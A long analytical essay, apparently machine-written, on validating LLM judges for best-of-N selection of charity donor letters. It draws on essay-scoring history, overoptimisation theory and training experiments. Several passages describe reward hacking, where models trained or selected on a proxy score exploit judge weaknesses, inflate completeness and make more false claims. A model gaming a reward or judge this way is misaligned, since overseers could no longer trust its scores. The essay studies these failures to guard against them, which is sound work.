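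A high PRMSE still means only that the scorer predicts the scores raters would give the same text. For extrapolation, testers need a measure from outside the test. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) call such evidence critical. They describe a study they carried out in 2000 with an early version of e-rater and about 1,700 prospective graduate students. E-rater's scores on the students' test essays correlated .24 with grades on their other writing, compared with .38 for the scores of two human raters.

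Neither figure is high, since the human scores account for about 14% of the variance in the other grades and e-rater's for about 6%. The other writing was done on different topics and under different conditions, and its grades also contained errors, so even perfect scoring of a short exam essay might not have predicted those grades well.

The gap between .24 and .38 is more informative. The human scores probably contained something about these students' writing that carried over to other work and that e-rater missed, because noise in e-rater's scores is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the two raters' average had a reliability of .85, as on the GRE's issue essays, a perfect measure of the true score would have correlated about .41 with the other writing (.38 / √.85). For noise alone to reduce this to .24, e-rater's correlation would have to be about .58 with the true score and about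 .50 with a single rater. The correlation was already .42 and .37 on essays by experts who were trying to fool e-rater, and it was almost certainly higher than .50 on essays written in good faith.

The charity could run a similar test by sending two versions of a letter to random halves of its mailing list and recording who gives. If raters' preferences predict donations and the judge's don't, the judge has learned the wrong part of the raters' standard. Donations are also only a proxy, because a letter with an exaggerated claim might raise more money this year but lose donors' trust later. The charity should therefore also track complaints and repeat donations.

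### The Hewlett competition and NAPLAN

Two public disputes were about how strongly agreement with human raters supports the validity of automated scores. The first began in 2012, when the Hewlett Foundation sponsored the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP). Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared eight commercial engines and one university engine on eight sets of school essays. They concluded that the engines could agree with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

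Their case was strong for its time. Most earlier results came from vendors testing their own products on their own data. Here, all the engines scored the same unseen essays, which came from several states with different rubrics. The sets also varied in how hard they were for humans to score. Loukina and colleagues report that the correlation between human raters ranged from .63 to .85 across the sets. An engine that did well on all of them was not relying on a single question that happened to suit it.

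Les Perelman made several objections to the study. Half of the sets consisted of short answers about a source text, which raters graded largely on content, so they provided little evidence about essay scoring. From a reanalysis of the raw data, he concluded that the engines gave length far more weight than human raters did. The study also compared human raters with each other, but compared the engines with the resolved score, the final grade produced by combining the two ratings.

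The simple model of ratings can be used to check the last objection. If two raters correlate .74, an engine exactly as accurate as one of them correlates about .79 with their average, because the average is less noisy than a single rating. The engine looks better by .05 but is only equally accurate. The resolved score is the grade a student actually receives, so Shermis and Hamner's defenders can fairly call it the right target for an engine. The humans should then be compared with it too, but that comparison favors them, because each rater's own grade is part of the average, which raises the correlation to about .93. Comparing both the engine and the raters with the true score avoids both biases. Perelman's objection therefore defeats the claim that the engines had matched human raters, but the best engines may still have come close.

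Australia's dispute over automated scoring concerned NAPLAN, the national tests of literacy and numeracy. The authority in charge planned to have computers score the writing test as it moved online. This was expected to give faster results and hold every pupil to the same standard, and trials suggested that engines could match human markers on the test's detailed rubric. The official research report, *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program*, acknowledged critics such as Perelman but argued that much of the debate lacked a clear definition of what a given writing test measures. This is a fair point, because an engine's inability to assess argument matters only if the test is supposed to measure argument.

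The New South Wales Teachers Federation, a trade union, commissioned Perelman to review the plan. Perelman argued that the engines could not assess ideas or detect false statements, that pupils could learn to exploit them, and that schools would end up teaching pupils to write for a machine. Education ministers dropped the plan in early 2018. Perelman later also criticised the human-scored test for giving too much weight to spelling and other mechanical skills. If that criticism is right, high agreement with the test's human markers was a poor reason to adopt an engine, and keeping those markers did not correct the weighting.

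Better agreement statistics would not have settled the Australian dispute, because the two sides disagreed mostly about consequences. The authority had evidence about how engines scored essays that pupils wrote for human markers, but nobody knew how pupils would write after several years of automated scoring. Engineers who want to train a language model on a judge's scores face a similar problem. Best-of-N raises fewer questions of this kind because it doesn't change the model.

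### A checklist for an LLM judge

The table adapts these standards to a judge that picks one draft from several. The numerical limits come from exams, so they are only starting points for this use.

| Step | What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Squared correlation with the true score within prompts, on a large random sample of drafts with two independent ratings each | Below .70, or below what one careful rater achieves |
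| Scoring | Agreement with each set of ratings separately | The judge agrees much better with one set |
| Scoring | Edits and attacks, with human ratings of the edited drafts | The score rises further than the ratings justify |
| Generalisation | A second run, a reworded rubric and a campaign the judge has not seen | A different draft often wins |
| Generalisation | Average difference from human ratings for each kind of draft, after subtracting the overall difference | More than 0.10 standard deviations |
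| Extrapolation | Relation to an outcome outside the ratings, such as repeat donations | Much weaker than for human ratings |
| Use | The cost of sending a bad letter, and who would notice it | Serious harm, with nobody reading the letter first |
| Consequences | How the letters, the readers and the staff change over several months | Letters become alike, or staff stop reading them |

The charity should record the judge's exact version, its instructions and example drafts at each score level, much as exam developers should under the 2014 Standards. If the provider updates the judge, the earlier results may no longer hold.

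A judge can miss the .70 limit and still be worth using. Suppose a judge is as accurate as e-rater is on GRE issue essays, where the squared correlation with the true score is about .84. If the charity's drafts are half as varied as those essays and the judge's errors stay the same size, that squared correlation falls to about .57. A single human rater would reach .42 on the same drafts, and the average of two would reach .59. The judge would fail a standard designed for exams but do nearly as well as two people. An exam board that rejects an engine can hire more raters, but the charity might otherwise just send the first draft it gets. It could reasonably accept this judge for routine appeals if the attacks found nothing serious, and have a person choose the letter when a mistake would do real harm.

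The accuracy figures, though, all describe drafts that nobody has selected by score. Exam boards can validate engines this way because each candidate submits one essay and keeps its score. The charity sends only the letter with the highest proxy score out of sixteen, so a judge whose average matches the human average over the whole pool can still overrate the letters that are sent. Those letters are in effect a subgroup, and none of the four rules requires checking it.

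## Calculating what selection does to true quality

The charity can calculate the expected true quality of the highest-scoring of sixteen drafts. The result depends heavily on the scorer's errors at the highest scores, where the charity has the fewest ratings.

### When scores and quality follow bell curves

The simplest case is also the kindest to the scorer. Measure proxy scores and true quality in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose the two are jointly normal with correlation r. Each then follows a bell curve, and for every draft

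true quality = r × proxy score + remainder

where the remainder averages zero whatever the score. Best-of-N picks a draft by its score alone, so it raises the first term and leaves the average remainder at zero. If m is the average highest value among N independent draws from a standard bell curve, then for the selected draft

average true quality = r × m

m is about 1.03 for N = 4, 1.77 for N = 16, 2.34 for N = 64 and 2.83 for N = 256. With an r of .80, the best of sixteen drafts is on average 1.41 standard deviations better than an unselected draft, which puts it above about 92% of what the model writes. Generating 256 drafts, sixteen times as many, adds only another 0.85 standard deviations. The gain flattens because each new draft is less likely to outscore the best one so far, but it never reverses as long as r is positive.

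Personnel psychologists use the same formula to calculate the value of a hiring test. In the 1940s, Hubert Brogden showed that the correlation r between a test and job performance equals the share of the possible gain that the test delivers. If an employer would gain m by hiring on future performance itself, hiring on the test would gain them r × m.

Landesberg calls this share "recovery" and measured it for five LLM judges, each choosing among four answers to the same set of about 500 prompts. If the formula holds, recovery should equal the correlation within prompts.

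| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | .87 | .70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .59 | .42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | .56 | .47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | .47 | .27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | .31 | .23 | 19% |

The two columns agree to within six points for every judge, even though real scores are clustered and don't follow a bell curve. Predictions based on the correlation over all texts would have been too optimistic for every judge. These judges chose among only four answers, so the results are weak evidence about larger values of N.

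### Similar drafts weaken the correlation

The r in the formula is the judge's correlation with true quality, not with one person's rating. If the judge correlates .69 with one rater and two raters correlate .74 with each other, the correction for rater error that Casabianca and colleagues use gives r = .69 / √.74 = .80.

That r describes the texts in the validation set, which probably vary more than sixteen drafts from one model. The correlation falls when true quality varies less, an effect testing specialists call range restriction. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent error, an r of .80 means that true quality accounts for .64 of the variance in scores. With the variance of true quality in the validation set scaled to 1, the error variance is (1 − .64) / .64, or about .56. If the standard deviation of true quality is half as large among the charity's drafts, its variance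 falls to .25 while the error variance stays the same. True quality then accounts for .25 / (.25 + .56), or 31%, of the variance in scores, and r is the square root of that, about .55.

The charity gains less from selection because r is lower and the standard deviation of quality among its drafts is half that of the validation set. On the validation set's scale, the best of sixteen drafts is .55 × 1.77 × .5, or 0.49, better than average. A charity that used the original r and spread would have expected 1.41.

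Landesberg ran a small pilot that resembles the charity's situation. One model wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts, a judge scored them, and a stronger judge supplied the reference labels. The correlation was .70 overall but .29 within prompts, and recovery was only 2%. The recovery figure could easily be far off, because there were only 24 prompts and the judge gave tied scores in 69% of comparisons, which left many choices to chance. In Landesberg's main sample of 5,000 prompts, 81% of the variance in the labels came from differences between prompts, which best-of-N cannot use. The charity can avoid the correction by estimating r within prompts on drafts from the model it uses.

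### The winner's curse

Even in this benign case, the winning draft's score overstates its quality. Suppose the scorer uses the same scale as the raters, and its scores are true quality plus independent error, with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. The best of sixteen drafts will score about 78.8 on average, which is 8.8 points above the average draft. If scores correlate with true quality at r = .80, only 64% of that lead comes from higher true quality. The winner's true quality therefore averages 75.7, and the other 3.2 points of its score are error.

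This overestimate is the winner's curse, an auction effect that Khalaf and colleagues describe, and it grows with N. With 256 drafts, the top score would be about 84.1, but that draft's true quality would be about 79.0, an overestimate of 5.1 points.

The letter has still improved, from 75.7 to 79.0, so an inflated winning score doesn't mean that the charity has selected too hard. But nobody should report that score as an estimate of the letter's quality. The charity can correct the estimate by pulling the score towards the average, as testers do when they estimate true scores, but this doesn't improve its choice of letter.

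### A rare flaw that always wins

The formula fails when the scorer makes a kind of mistake that does not show up in its overall correlation. Suppose 1% of the model's drafts contain an invented quotation from a beneficiary, and the scorer ranks these drafts above all others. Raters would put them 2 standard deviations below average. All other drafts follow the benign case, with an r of .80.

The chance that none of N drafts has the flaw is .99 multiplied by itself N times. Call this chance c. When no draft has the flaw, the winner's quality averages .80 × m, and otherwise it is −2. So

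average true quality = c × .80 × m − 2 × (1 − c)

For N = 16, c is .85, and the result is .85 × 1.41 − 2 × .15, or about 0.91. The table gives the other results and those for a flaw that occurs in 0.1% of drafts.

| N | No flaw | Flaw in 0.1% of drafts | Flaw in 1% of drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.41 | 1.36 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 1.88 | 1.63 | 0.04 |
| 256 | 2.26 | 1.30 | −1.67 |

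With the more common flaw, quality peaks at an N of about 12. By N = 64, the selected draft is no better than the first draft the charity gets, and by N = 256 it is much worse. With the rarer flaw, quality peaks at an N of about 75. The proxy score rises throughout, so someone watching only the scores would think the drafts were steadily improving.

A random sample of 100 validation texts has a 37% chance of containing no example of the 1% flaw and a 90% chance of containing none of the 0.1% flaw. To have a 95% chance of including at least one example, the charity would need to rate about 300 texts for the first flaw and 3,000 for the second. Even then, the problem might not show in the correlation. If flawed drafts score 4 standard deviations above average, which is enough to beat nearly any clean draft, a flaw in 0.1% of drafts lowers the correlation only from .80 to .78.

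The example is extreme because the flaw always wins. A flaw that wins half the time would lower quality at a larger N. But *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports a decline of this kind, in which accuracy on school mathematics problems peaked at 79.3% and had fallen to 71.5% by N = 512.

### Errors with heavy tails

Selection can also fail without a single identifiable flaw in the scorer, if the scorer occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy score as true quality plus an independent error. They prove two results about how the average quality of texts scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold is much like raising N.

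If the chance of an error shrinks fast enough with its size, as it does on a bell curve, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected text rises without limit as N grows. Statisticians call such errors light-tailed. If the errors are heavy-tailed, with a tail sufficiently heavier than that of quality, average quality eventually returns to that of an unselected text.

This happens because the distribution of errors determines the most likely explanation for a very high score. If errors follow a bell curve, one above 4 standard deviations is about 43 times rarer than one above 3. Error alone is therefore unlikely to have produced an extreme score, and the draft is probably good as well as lucky. If errors instead have a heavy tail, with the chance of an error larger than x falling in proportion to 1/x³, one above 4 is only 2.4 times rarer than one above 3. The most likely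 explanation for an extreme score is then a single huge error, which by assumption is unrelated to quality. Such heavy tails make the winner no better than a random draft, whereas the invented quotation made it much worse.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses best-of-N selection when quality has an upper and a lower limit. With independent errors that follow a bell curve, the winner's quality approaches the maximum as N grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off between the average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average.

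They then simulated best-of-N with N up to 512. Four of the heavy-tailed distributions produced a downturn in quality at all six correlations they tried, and the downturn came later and was smaller when the correlation was higher. A fifth distribution is also heavy-tailed, but its tail is so close to a bell curve's that quality was still rising at N = 512. The theory implies that it must eventually fall, but an experiment that stops at 512 can't distinguish this case from one in which quality never falls.

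Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so capping or compressing them doesn't solve the problem. A judge that scores from 0 to 100 can rank the wrong drafts highest as easily as one with no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, and its scores followed a bell curve fairly closely. The team takes this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, although it saw only the scores. According to the theory, light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not have produced the decline that Gao and colleagues observed in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors in those experiments were not independent.

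### Errors that depend on quality

Independence is a strong assumption. A scorer may be less accurate on odd letters than on conventional ones, and odd letters may be worse on average. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality and follows a bell curve, yet selection doesn't improve true quality in the limit. There, drafts within one standard deviation of average quality get errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the scorer measures all other drafts perfectly. Only middling drafts can then get a very high score, so with enough selection a middling draft always wins.

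Gui and colleagues prove that if the scorer's errors are largest for the worst drafts, best-of-N ends up choosing worse drafts than random selection would, even though every error follows a bell curve. In one simulation where this happened, the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out roughly when such a decline begins. They study problems with right and wrong answers, but the charity could apply the idea to letters it would and wouldn't be willing to send. Suppose the scores of both kinds follow bell curves, with a higher average for acceptable letters and a wider spread for unacceptable ones. Selecting from a few drafts helps because the difference in averages matters more than the difference in spread, but with many drafts the wider spread means the highest-scoring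 letter is probably unacceptable.

The best score in a group of n drafts lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the group's average, where log is the natural logarithm. Yano and colleagues set the two groups' best scores equal and solve for the number of drafts:

N = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Suppose acceptable letters score one point higher on average than unacceptable ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The formula gives an N of about 23 if the unacceptable letters' standard deviation is 1.4, and about 259 if it is 1.3. With a sample of 100 unacceptable letters, an estimate of 1.3 has a margin of error of nearly 0.2, so the charity couldn't tell these two cases apart. Yano and colleagues also warn that the formula gives the N at which the best score among unacceptable letters catches up with the best among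 acceptable ones, which is not exactly the N at which quality peaks.

### How often quality can turn

Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem that seems to limit these possibilities to four. Under the theorem, as N grows, average true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Which pattern occurs depends on how quality changes with the proxy score at the two ends of the ranking.

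| Pattern | Quality among the lowest scorers | Quality among the highest scorers | Effect of raising N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises with score | Rises with score | Always helps |
| Reward hacking | Rises with score | Falls with score | Helps, then harms |
| Reward grokking | Falls with score | Rises with score | Harms, then helps |
| Immediate decline | Falls with score | Falls with score | Always harms |

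The theorem assumes that true quality is bounded, as it is on any rating scale, that no two texts have the same proxy score, and that the drafts are independent samples from one fixed model. It also assumes that more selection always shifts probability towards texts with higher proxy scores, which is true of best-of-N.

These assumptions aren't sufficient. In one counterexample, 1% of drafts have the flaw, as before, and 1 in 10,000 is a superb letter that outranks even the flawed ones and is 3 standard deviations better than average. Average quality is then 0.91 at N = 16, −1.56 at N = 256 and 2.32 at N = 20,000, so it changes direction twice. Cutting off the extremes of the bell curve to put limits on quality would barely change these figures.

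Gui and colleagues supply the missing condition, which concerns how average true quality varies across all the drafts a model might write when they are ranked by proxy score. They prove that as N rises, the average true quality of the selected draft can't change direction more often than this curve does. If the curve has a single peak, quality changes direction at most once, and the conclusion of Khalaf and colleagues holds. A scorer that overrates one kind of text probably produces a single peak, but a scorer with several unrelated weaknesses may not if each dominates a different stretch of the ranking. Methods that stop raising N at the first sign of decline depend on the curve having a single peak.

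The same curve shows which drafts are likely to win at a given N. A draft wins only if the other N − 1 all score lower. If u is the share of the model's drafts that score below it, the chance of this is u^(N − 1), which is tiny unless u is close to 1. The winner comes from the top 1% of scores 15% of the time when N is 16, 47% when N is 64 and 92% when N is 256. Gui and colleagues use this to put an upper limit on the damage from a fault near the top. If the scorer goes wrong only in the top 0.1% of its ranking, the fault can change the average result of best-of-16 by at most 1.6% of the range from the worst possible quality to the best, so a modest N protects against faults that are rare enough.

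### Measuring selection pressure

N is a convenient measure of selection pressure for best-of-N, but training has no N. To compare best-of-N with training, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a process has moved from the original model. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely a text has become, averaged over the texts that the new process produces. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed.

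For best-of-N the calculation is short. Selection makes a draft at rank u likelier by a factor of N × u^(N−1). The logarithm of this is log N + (N − 1) × log u, and among winners log u averages −1/N. The divergence is therefore

log N − (N − 1) / N

which is 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16, 3.17 for N = 64 and 4.55 for N = 256. Each fourfold increase in N adds less than 1.4.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper limit. If a model can give just two answers, each half the time, selection can at most double the chance of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula keeps growing without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when the model is very unlikely to write the same text twice. For N = 16, if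 no single letter has a chance above one in a million, it is too high by less than 0.0005. The charity can therefore treat the formula as exact for letters, but not for one-word answers.

The divergence measures selection pressure, but the effect of that pressure on quality depends on the scorer. If the charity chose whichever of sixteen letters came last in alphabetical order, the divergence would be 1.84, the same as with an excellent judge.

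A low divergence doesn't make a training process safe either. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an enormous average proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model, just by producing texts with extreme scores slightly more often. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-N avoids this failure for a class of moderately heavy tails, because the average proxy score can grow no faster than a power of log N. This limits how inflated the winning score can get, but it doesn't guarantee that any of the increase is quality, so true quality could still return to average.

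### The curve of 2022

Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence to summarise their best-of-N experiments in a single formula. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in true quality (which they measured with a larger reward model) is roughly

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the scorer's errors offset that improvement. The curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α / (2β). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a divergence of 4 and an N of about 147.

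The benign case is close to the curve with β = 0. For the four values of N above, m is about 1.3 times d, so the gain is about 1.3 × r × d. On this reading, α reflects the ordinary correlation between score and quality, and β reflects everything the benign case leaves out.

The formula gave researchers a common way to describe overoptimisation. Its two coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, but less regularly with the amount of training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 work found no explicit law for the size of the preference dataset.

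The parabola is a risky way to forecast a decline because it assumes that trouble builds up gradually. For the flaw that occurs in 0.1% of drafts, a parabola fitted to the gains at N = 4, 16 and 64 passes close to all three points, but it predicts a gain of about 1.9 at N = 256, where the real gain is 1.30. It also puts the turning point at an N in the billions instead of about 75.

### What ratings can reveal

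The charity can calculate m and the KL divergence from N alone. With two ratings each for a few hundred drafts, it could roughly estimate r within prompts and how much true quality varies among the drafts. If those ratings cover the high scorers, it could also check whether quality is still rising with score in, say, the top 5% of the ranking. That range matters for best-of-16 because the winner comes from it a little over half the time.

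By contrast, the turning point can depend on drafts that nobody has rated, as can the frequency of a rare flaw, the shape of the error's tail and the number of times quality changes direction. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool of drafts can guarantee that quality keeps rising once N exceeds the size of the pool.

Proxy scores are plentiful, but their distribution can't replace human ratings. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) treats the upper tail of the proxy scores as a main driver of distortion, and measuring that tail needs no human ratings. But two scorers can produce identical sets of scores even if one gives its highest scores to the best drafts and the other to the worst. Gui and colleagues make this objection, and in their tests the spread of the top scores did not help predict where limiting N would improve results.

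If the charity rates n random drafts and finds no serious flaw, it can be 95% confident that such flaws occur in fewer than about 3/n of all drafts. The table assumes the worst case, in which flaws occur at that limit. As before, r is .80, and a flawed draft always wins and is 2 standard deviations below average in quality.

| Random drafts rated, none flawed | Flaw could still occur in | Average quality at N = 16 | Average quality at N = 256 |
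|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% of drafts | 0.10 | −2.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% of drafts | 1.25 | −0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% of drafts | 1.40 | 1.95 |

After 100 clean ratings, the charity can't rule out that best-of-16 is hardly better than sending the first draft. After 1,000, it can expect most of the benign gain of 1.41 at N = 16, but best-of-256 could still be worthless. If drafts with a flaw always outscore the others, checking for the flaw by reading the top scorers from a very large pool, as in the attack tests, takes less work than rating random drafts.

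## Testing the predictions on best-of-N and on training

The charity can't calculate its turning point in advance, but it can look at what happened when others selected texts by score. The history of essay scoring suggests six outcomes. The table gives separate verdicts on each for best-of-N and for training a model on the score. "Supported by models" means that stronger programs, not people, judged true quality.

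| Prediction | In essay scoring | Best-of-N | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection helps at first, then helps less or does harm | E-rater did well on honest essays and badly on essays written to fool it | People confirm the early gain; only answer keys and models show later harm | Mixed |
| Length, formatting and polished tone grow faster than quality | Test takers padded their essays and used rare words | Untested | Supported by models |
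| The scorer overrates winners more often than it underrates them | Experts could easily make e-rater score too high, but rarely too low | Supported by models | Supported by models |
| Agreement on ordinary outputs overstates agreement on winners | E-rater came within a point of a rater on 93% of honest essays and 65% of attack essays | Supported, mostly indirectly | Supported by models |
| Outputs converge on stock forms | Test takers memorised shell text and templates | Untested | Supported for planted biases |
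| Patches close known tricks and leave others open | New templates replaced those that detectors caught | Mixed | Mixed |

### Where the comparison is weak

Essay engines have scored stranger texts than the charity's scorer will, such as the grammatical nonsense that BABEL generated. A language model asked for a donor letter almost never writes nonsense. Its usual fault is writing a fluent letter with little content.

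The model also lacks a test taker's motive to please the scorer, and the charity generates only sixteen drafts per prompt. If one draft in 10,000 contains a trick, a trick will appear among the sixteen drafts for about one prompt in 625.

Unlike e-rater, LLM judges can follow what a text means, but they often do so loosely. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 53,447 cases in which an LLM judge credited an answer with meeting a criterion and three stronger models all disagreed. In 33% of them, the criterion had two parts and the answer met only one. In another 21%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the specific claim the criterion required. BABEL would not fool a judge like this, but the judge might accept a letter that mentions results without giving any.

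Training on the score is much closer to years of coaching. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a model went through 12,519 prompts five times, writing several answers to each prompt every time. The training method, GRPO, compares the answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely in future. Each step is like a small best-of-N selection whose result changes the model. Even with two answers per prompt on each pass, a trick that occurs once in 10,000 answers would turn up about a dozen times, and each time training could make it more common.

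### Gains from selection, and where they end

The best human evidence for best-of-N comes from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025). They trained a reward model on 1,000 machine-written passages, each in its original form and as edited by a professional writer. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B then wrote 100 new drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. For each draft, a model produced 20 edited versions, and the reward model picked one. Nine professional writers compared the results, with three ranking the versions of each draft: the first draft, the selected edit and a randomly chosen edit.

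Out of three versions, the selected edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the first draft 2.26. The selected edit therefore beat a rival about 71% of the time on average, and it ranked best in every genre and for both models. Most of the gain came from selection, since a random edit was only slightly better than no edit. The study may understate the benefit of selection, because the team had already discarded every edit that scored below the first draft, which made the random edit better than average.

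A scorer doesn't have to be very accurate to produce a result like this. In the bell-curve model of selection, if a scorer correlates .4 with true quality, the draft it picks from 20 would beat a random draft about 71% of the time, assuming the writers judged without error. This is encouraging for the charity, which uses a similar N and also wants persuasive prose. But the study tested only one value of N, so we can't tell from it whether the gain was still growing or had begun to shrink.

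A second experiment with human rankings, in *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), compared several reward models with each other, so it doesn't show how much any of them improves on a random story. Llama-3.1-70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two people independently ranked each set of 16, and a senior annotator settled their differences. Each reward model then chose one story from each set. In head-to-head comparisons, the team's own model, trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories, made the worse choice less than 30% of the time, so the reward model clearly matters at N = 16.

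Best-of-N selection can gain little when the scorer is weak. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared its choices with reference scores supplied with the dataset. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and its choices achieved 21% of the possible gain. It used only about 20 different scores, so ties for first place were very common and were broken at random.

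The clearest declines come from tasks with answer keys. Besides the school mathematics problems discussed earlier, Yu and colleagues tested two harder sets. A small Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and a general reward model chose one.

| Problems | Highest accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
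| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On the last set, heavy selection left almost no correct answers. An answer key can't share the scorer's biases, so these declines are real. Their size may not carry over to letters, though, because correct solutions are rare among hundreds of wrong ones, while most of the charity's drafts would be acceptable.

Khalaf and colleagues tested best-of-N on general instructions, using a large reward model instead of an answer key to judge the answers. A small language model, with 1.4 billion parameters, had written 12,600 answers to each prompt. Much smaller reward models learned to imitate the large one's preferences, in some runs from data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. As N grew, the large model's score for the selected answer sometimes rose and then fell. In a separate simulation, they made the proxy score fall as true quality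 rose within the top 5% of the ranking. Once N reached about 50, a selection rule that sometimes passes over the top-scoring answer beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10%.

The evidence of harm comes from small models, weak scorers and, in the clearest cases, hundreds of drafts. At N = 20, with a scorer built for the task, professional writers preferred the results. None of these experiments had people rate subjective writing at increasing values of N, which would be needed to find a turning point for letters. There is good reason to expect an improvement from best-of-16 with a validated scorer, but almost no evidence from human readers on whether best-of-500 would help or harm.

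Training can also improve subjective writing by human standards. Li and colleagues trained a story model with their reward model and compared it with its starting version on 300 new prompts. People preferred the trained model's story 72.4% of the time and the starting model's 17.5%, and called the rest ties. The reward model had matched screenwriters on only 68% of test pairs, so training on a fairly inaccurate score can still help. The team also trained a story model with a conventional reward model that matched screenwriters on 54% of pairs, keeping everything else the same. People preferred the stories from the model trained with the more accurate reward model 62.7% of the time, so accuracy still mattered. The results cover only the finished model, so they don't show whether an earlier version was better.

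Mahmoud and colleagues tracked quality throughout training in their rubric experiments. Each rubric was a checklist of weighted items, and the reward was the share of the total weight that a judge considered met. They trained one medical model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They tested both models on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. With the weak judge, the score peaked at .293 after 200 steps, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger judge, the score was still improving at the end of training, when it reached .316.

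A better judge appears to postpone the turning point, but the results look worse when answers are judged without the rubric. Three frontier models compared answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answer on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without one. Even the science model trained with the stronger judge, which came closest to parity, won only 37.6% of the comparisons without a rubric.

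No people graded either comparison. The three models matched expert graders on individual criteria about as well as experts match each other, but this doesn't validate the models' overall preferences, which may have favored shorter answers. The trained model also made more incorrect claims, which is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste. Training on a subjective score has thus produced a clear gain in one experiment, judged by people, and an apparent loss in another, judged by strong models. The two experiments differ in task, scorer and model size, so we can't tell which of these explains the opposite results.

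### Length, formatting and polish

E-rater's scores for machine-written essays show that polish can inflate a score without added length. Zhong and colleagues asked every model for about 500 words, and the newer ones mostly complied. When e-rater's features are converted from logarithms, a typical GPT-4o essay has about 12 elements of 44 words each, compared with 8 elements of 73 words in essays that people wrote in 2021. GPT-4o also used longer words, averaging 5.9 letters against 5.1, and made fewer mechanical errors. E-rater's formula rewards most of these differences, which fits Hao's point that a language model can supply polish without reasoning.

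This explains how polish can mislead a scorer, but those essays weren't chosen by best-of-N selection. Testing the prediction for best-of-N would require measuring length, formatting and quality in the winners as N increases. The nearest evidence comes from Xia and colleagues, who asked scorers to pick the best of four stories. GPT-4o succeeded 73% of the time when the best story differed mainly in fluency, and about 64% of the time when it differed mainly in creativity. Selection with such a judge should therefore improve fluency more reliably than creativity. This is a weaker claim than the prediction, because in the fluency cases the more fluent story really was better.

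Some judges do seem to prefer machine polish to good writing. In one set of 1,120 pairs, Chakrabarty and colleagues compared human passages with machine-written ones, and GPT-4o agreed with the expert label only 7.5% of the time. Random choices would have agreed about 50% of the time, so its errors were systematic. The charity's drafts are all machine-written, so this bias can't make a judge reject a human letter, but it may count against the draft that sounds least like a machine.

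There is direct evidence from training. The medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the stronger judge gained 1.07 points in completeness on a seven-point scale. According to the three frontier models, it lost 2.91 points in conciseness, 1.10 in relevance and 0.85 in factual correctness.

The weighting of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90% of the weight went to criteria for what an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% to criteria for errors it should avoid. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. It is easier to list what a good answer includes than all the ways an answer can go wrong, so a charity that writes a rubric for its letters is likely to create the same imbalance. The study didn't change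 the weights to see whether the answers improved, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

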